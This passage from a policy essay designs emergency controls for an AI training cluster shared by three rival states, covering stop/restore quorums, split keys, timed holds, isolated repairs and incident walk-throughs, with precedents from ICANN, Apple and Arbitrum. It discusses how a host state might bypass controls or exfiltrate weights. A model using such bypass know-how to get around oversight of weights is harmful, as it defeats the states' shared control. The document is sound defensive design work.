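Emergency actions differ in how much harm a mistaken approval can cause, so the quorum can depend on the effect of the action.

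| Effect | Examples | Who may order it in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Halt a job, cut the outside network, close a person's sessions, turn off power to protect people or equipment | Any one state |
| Restoring | Return servers to the latest software and settings that all three states approved, then restart from the latest valid checkpoint | One approver from each of any two states |
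| Altering or reading | Run new code, change a policy, read or export weights | Nobody; the ordinary rules still apply |

Stopping wastes computing time but gives nobody the weights. Restoring needs more consent because it puts the cluster back to work, perhaps before anyone understands what went wrong. It is still fairly safe, since a deceived approver can bring back only software her own state has already accepted. During a joint run, restoring needs only two approvers from two states, while the ordinary rule requires every state's approval. Altering and reading still need the ordinary approvals because the states might never be able to undo the harm.

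Apple has set a similar rule for reading data in Private Cloud Compute. The system must contain no privileged interface that would let Apple's reliability staff bypass the privacy guarantees, even during a severe outage. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* extends the rule to hardware that Google operates in its data centres. For components that could leak user data, evidence of what software is running must rest on security hardware from at least two independent vendors.

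Apple's service is useful support for having no emergency route to weights, with two reservations. First, Apple still controls all the software. Second, the service keeps no user data after answering a request, so staff can wipe a faulty server without losing much, whereas a training run has to keep its weights for months.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a partial precedent for restoring too. It lets a customer appoint a team that can release protected backups when the customer has lost its main account, even to an account outside its organization. This works because it doesn't depend on the lost account. But it gives the customer access to the backed-up data, whereas a restore command on the cluster should load approved software and weights without showing them to anyone.

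The division works only if engineers build the stop command in advance. Arbitrum, a blockchain network, lacked one when it responded in April 2026 to the theft of about $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that Arbitrum's emergency council froze part of the money. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council replaced part of the network's code with a version that could send a transaction in the thief's name, used it to move the money to a frozen address, then restored the original code.

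Forum members mostly praised the result, but one pointed out that the same method could impersonate anyone, and several asked for clear rules on when the council may use such powers. The equivalent on a cluster would be halting a job by installing a new network driver, so an approver who agreed to a stop would have agreed to new code.

### Stops as sabotage, and repairs that need new code

If any state can stop a joint training run, a state that is falling behind its rivals can stop it repeatedly. This is a serious drawback, but a rule against it would mostly restrict the guest states, because the host can always turn off the electricity.

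The states can limit the damage by letting any one of them stop a job but not decide how long it stays stopped. After a state orders a stop, the job could be held for up to 12 hours even if the other two want to restart it. After that, any two states can restart it. Each state might get two of these holds a month. On 10,000 accelerators, two full holds would waste 240,000 accelerator-hours, about 3 percent of the month's capacity. A state that has used both holds can still stop the job, but the other two may restart it immediately.

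The launch software normally restarts a crashed job without approval, so it has to treat an emergency stop differently from a crash. The stop command also shouldn't be able to delete checkpoints. Nothing should delay a technician who needs to cut power because someone is in danger. Because one state can order the stop, this arrangement doesn't conflict with NIST's caution about two-person rules during safety emergencies.

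Restoring the last approved version will not fix every emergency, because that version may contain the flaw that caused it. Some repairs need new code. One option is to keep the job stopped until all three states have reviewed the repair. If they take two days, the cluster loses 480,000 accelerator-hours.

They can avoid some of these delays by approving simpler versions beforehand, such as one that turns off remote logins and optional network features. Switching to such a version would count as restoring. But engineers have to test the fallback versions together, since a safe storage program may not work with the fallback network driver.

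Some flaws will affect every prepared version. The design then leaves the cluster idle, and I can't see a way to avoid this without letting someone introduce new code by inventing an emergency. Whether the states should accept the downtime depends on what the cluster is used for. A training run can resume a week later, but if hospitals relied on a finished model running on the same machines, waiting might do more harm. The states should put such a service on a separate cluster with different rules.

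### The keys to the internet's domain names

The domain name system (DNS) has an emergency plan that involves keyholders in many countries, and its managers have had to use it. Computers can check signatures on DNS answers, which ultimately depend on one root key. ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, manages the key through its IANA staff.

Every three months, IANA normally flies keyholders to one of two sites in California and Virginia for a ceremony. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the site's seven "crypto officers" to activate the device that holds the root key. Each officer has a key to an on-site safe deposit box containing a smart-card credential for the device. The policy sets the PIN on every smart card to 11223344, so the protection comes from the boxes, the safes and the witnesses. After activating the device, the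 officers stay while it signs the material the DNS will need for the next few months.

If every such device fails, IANA can rebuild the root key from an encrypted backup. Seven other people hold shares of the key that decrypts the backup, and any five shares are enough. Each holder has to prove once a year that they still have their share.

According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, two of the seven share holders are from the United States, and the others are from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago. Any five shares therefore come from at least four countries. The seven officers for each site come from seven different countries.

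The policy doesn't guarantee this spread, because it requires the keyholders to come from separate organizations but has no rule about countries. In 2020, three of the seven officers for the Virginia site were based in the United States, and ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) included a ceremony with only US-based people. On a shared cluster, such a ceremony would be a single-nation bypass. A, B and C should write the required number of states into the rule instead of relying on whom they appoint.

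The plan's first serious test came on February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony was due in California. Staff were replacing a lock when a safe would not open. The lock accepted the combination but the bolt didn't move, according to Davies's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*. Drilling took about 20 hours over two days, partly because it triggered the lock's anti-burglary defences. The ceremony took place less than four days late. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reported no interruption to the service, and the Virginia site was available as a replacement.

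The pandemic then disrupted the next ceremony. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that spreading keyholders around the world normally reduces risk, but during the pandemic it made bringing them together hard. This is the same failure of independence as in the cable example, since one event stopped almost everyone from travelling.

ICANN had ranked four options in advance, from an ordinary ceremony to suspending signatures altogether, and named who could decide to move from each option to the next. Four keyholders each sent their credentials to a different ICANN employee near the California site. Seven people held the ceremony at the site while the keyholders took part remotely. They produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so no other ceremony was needed that year.

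Myasoedov (2020), a mailing list subscriber, had warned that using credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the system. ICANN tried to preserve that confidence with an outside auditor and a live video stream, but the employees who held the credentials all worked for one organization in one country.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) goes further, directing staff to film the event and drill open the boxes if the officers can't attend and time is short. The operator can therefore act without the keyholders, but not secretly if it follows the procedure. This is reasonable for the DNS, because losing all signatures could cause failures worldwide and IANA can replace a compromised key. It would be a poor choice for model weights, because replacing a key doesn't retrieve a stolen copy.

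Signatures made in advance gave ICANN time to repair a safe and rearrange a ceremony. The states sharing a cluster can also sign approved software and fallback versions before they need them, check every keyholder's share each year, and agree on who may start each stage of an emergency plan. But IANA plans ceremonies around at least 30 days' notice, which is too slow for an emergency such as overheating, when operators may have only minutes.

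### Approvers on call

The simplest way to get a fast answer is to pay staff to be on duty around the clock. Covering one post takes 168 hours a week, or about five people once leave is included. Two posts in each of three states would need about 30 people.

A second approver on duty in each state makes it much more likely that all three states answer. If each approver independently misses 5 percent of calls, the chance that neither answers is 0.05² = 0.25 percent. All three states then answer in 0.9975³ = 99.3 percent of emergencies, about as often as at least two of the three would answer with one approver each. The second approver also gives an attacker more people to bribe. If either approver can approve for a state, and each is compromised with probability 0.02, the chance that all three states have a compromised approver rises from 0.0008 to 0.006 percent, still far below the 0.12 percent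 for the two-state rule.

Extra staff don't help if their cable is cut or their government tells them to refuse. A rule that counts only people, and not the state or organization they belong to, can also give one group a veto by accident. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires nine of 12 council members to approve any emergency action, and recommends that no organization have more than three seats. Under that limit, nine members remain if one organization refuses. If three states each had four seats, only eight members would remain after one state refused, so any state could block emergency action.

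### Keys split among the states

When the network is down, approvers can't send signatures, but engineers can still carry keys to the machines. The states could seal an emergency credential and divide it so that any two of them can reconstruct it.

The usual method treats the secret as the value at which a line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 5x, with each result reduced to its remainder after division by 17. A receives the point (1, 12), B receives (2, 0) and C receives (3, 5). Any two of them can combine their points to find the line and the secret, but one holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any of the 17 possible values. Real systems use a very large number in place of 17.

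Anyone who assembles the credential might keep a copy. The states should therefore combine the parts only inside tamper-resistant hardware, limit the credential to the restore command, and replace it after each use. B and C should also store their parts where the host can't drill into the box, so a courier may need several hours to bring one. If C's part is lost, the two-of-three rule becomes two-of-two until someone notices and replaces it.

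The key to the weights is harder to divide, because restarting a joint run requires decrypting a checkpoint, and any two states that can assemble the key can also use it to read the weights at home. One solution is to require all three parts of the key and store standby copies in a ring. State A keeps a sealed device containing B's part, B keeps one containing C's, and C keeps one containing A's. Each device releases its copy only to a server running approved software, and only after two states have approved a restore. The copy expires after a week unless the part's owner renews it.

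If C is unreachable, A and B can restart the run with their own parts and C's standby part. A can't restart it alone, even by breaking open the device it keeps, because it would still have only two of the three parts. A and B together could try to break open C's device, so C's protection against them depends on the hardware. If C stops trusting them, it can let its standby part expire, which restores its veto but leaves the cluster more vulnerable to a lockout.

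### Delayed access that others can block

Another design lets one state request access alone and proceed after, say, 12 hours unless another state objects. This is suitable when the other states are merely busy. If a cluster of 10,000 accelerators sits idle during the delay, it loses 120,000 accelerator-hours.

Cryptocurrency projects use related designs. The council at ENS, a naming service on the Ethereum blockchain, can cancel decisions that threaten the project but can't start any of its own, according to ENS's *Security Council*. Arbitrum's council can bypass the usual waiting periods only in a security emergency. These delays can be important. Gizmodo's *Crypto Project Details Alleged 6-Month North Korean Intel Op* reports that Drift, another cryptocurrency project, removed its waiting period shortly before thieves took about $285 million in April 2026.

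Treating silence as consent is dangerous between rival states because A, if it controls the cable, can keep a notice from reaching B and C. The chance that both miss it can then be far higher than the 0.25 percent expected if each independently had a 5 percent chance of missing it. The cluster could require signed receipts from B and C before the delay begins, but then an unreachable state can block access again. Without receipts, delayed access is a single-nation bypass, because the host can suppress the warning. The states should use it only for actions they would tolerate even if nobody saw the warning.

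### Repairing an isolated machine

An engineer can safely have much more freedom on a machine that holds nothing secret. Suppose server 212 keeps crashing and only one of A's engineers is awake. The cluster could give her root access in this order:

1. The scheduler removes the server, and the network switches cut its connections to every other machine.
2. The server restarts and clears its memory, including the keys and weights. The states' verifiers refuse to send it new keys.
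3. The engineer receives a shell. She may run new code, since the server is no longer part of the shared cluster.
4. Before the server rejoins, the cluster erases its storage, reinstalls the approved software and firmware, and checks the result by attestation.

This lets her test an urgent repair without waiting for the other states, although they must still review it before it runs anywhere else. Restarting may also destroy the evidence she needs. The states should limit how many servers one state can isolate at a time, because a state could otherwise disrupt a training run under the pretext of repairing it.

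The isolation fails if A's engineers also control the switches, so the switches need the same protection as the approval system. Any server that someone has physically opened also needs an inspection, because malicious firmware that the attestation doesn't measure could survive the cleaning.

### A neutral custodian

The states could ask a custodian from a country outside the project to stand in for a missing state. A restore would then need either two states or one state and the custodian. If the custodian is as reachable and as easily compromised as a state, availability rises from 0.993 to 0.9995, while the chance of misuse roughly doubles, from 0.12 to 0.23 percent.

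These figures don't account for special pressure on the custodian, but A would know whom to bribe or threaten. A custodian who works at the cluster also needs the host's permission to be there. During the pandemic, ICANN discussed special guidance with the US government in case it needed help keeping access to its own key facility.

The custodian also needs engineers on duty who can judge a technical request, and the member states have to pay them without being able to influence them. A custodian may be more useful as a witness that runs its own thermometers and cameras and tells all three states whether an emergency is real, but cannot approve anything. That would help against invented emergencies, which are the larger source of risk in the calculation.

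### Ending emergency access

Emergency access should end even if everyone forgets about it. If its expiry depends on a server's own clock, an administrator might extend it by turning the clock back. It is safer for the other states' verifiers to stop renewing the temporary credential after, say, two hours.

Before training resumes, every affected server should restart and pass attestation. If all 1,250 servers restart in groups of 250 and each group takes ten minutes, the cluster loses 50 minutes, or about 8,300 accelerator-hours. Access that expires during a repair could leave a storage system half fixed, so a second state should be able to extend it.

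Attestation doesn't show what someone did during the emergency, so the cluster also has to confirm that the checkpoint belongs to the approved run and check for new accounts or changed settings. Without these checks, a two-hour emergency could leave one state with permanent access.

### A cooling failure at night

The three incidents below all take place under one combined design. On-call approvers handle most emergencies, with split keys in reserve. Engineers may repair isolated machines, and every emergency ends with access expiring and an attestation. Nobody can use delayed access for joint work, and the custodian serves only as a witness. A hosts the cluster.

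At 2:10 a.m., a cooling pump fails and temperatures rise. A's technician stops the joint run at 2:15 without asking anyone, then turns off the hottest servers. The last checkpoint is 25 minutes old, so the run loses about 4,200 accelerator-hours of work. B and C receive an alert, and the custodian's thermometers also show the high temperatures.

The technicians finish replacing the pump at 5:00. C's approvers don't answer, but one approver from A and one from B authorize a restore. The servers start in groups to avoid a surge in power use, and the verifiers check each group. Training resumes at 6:05, after almost four hours and about 38,000 idle accelerator-hours.

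If A had faked the failure, it would have gained only a delay, which it could also have caused by turning off the power. The greater danger is that smoke or an evacuation leaves A's technicians alone with the machines. Any server they opened during that time stays out of the run until engineers from another state have inspected it.

### A dead approval server

At noon, the approval server starts rejecting every request because one of its certificates has expired. The verifiers renew the run's storage keys separately, so the run can continue until it needs something that only the approval server can authorize.

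Approvers from B and C sign a restore request on their own devices. A small program on separate machines checks the two signatures and can only start software from the approved list. The previous version of the approval server contains the same expired certificate, so the program starts a fallback version with a spare certificate that all three states signed in advance. The fallback version must also load the newest policy.

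If the restore program is broken too, engineers from two states bring their parts of the sealed credential to the machine, which may take half a day. If that also fails, the states have to rebuild the approval server under the ordinary three-state rules. At Google, one engineer with an offline key could start the repair alone. If the training run crashed at the start of a two-day rebuild, the shared cluster might lose 480,000 accelerator-hours, a risk the states would have accepted when they ruled out one-person repairs.

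### A suspected theft in progress

At 3:00 a.m., C's monitoring shows server 212 sending data to an unknown address at 90 megabits a second. One of A's engineers has a session open on that server. Twenty minutes into the transfer, the server has sent 13.5 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of a two-terabyte model.

C cuts the outside network, closes the session and isolates the server without consulting anyone. This may warn the thief, but waiting would let more data leave. A separate link stays open for attestation messages, but it carries one megabit a second, so copying the model over it would take about six months. The run crashes when it loses server 212, and C's emergency stop prevents it from restarting for up to 12 hours.

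C's investigators want to read the server's memory, but it may contain weights, so they need the consent of all three states. Meanwhile, the server's storage key expires within the hour and the server clears its memory, destroying some evidence. Keeping the server running would preserve the evidence but leave the weights in a building that the suspected state controls. The investigators still have the copies of the log outside A.

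A and B may then want to restart the run over C's objection. A's vote should still count while A is under suspicion, because otherwise any state could remove a rival's vote by accusing it. However, the engineer whose session C closed can't cast that vote. Restarting the run gives A no new access to the weights, and the outside network stays closed.

If the alarm was false, C has used one of its two monthly holds and the run has lost up to 120,000 accelerator-hours. If the investigators find that the thief exploited a flaw in approved software, training can continue only in a version that avoids the flaw, and the network stays closed until all three states approve a repair.
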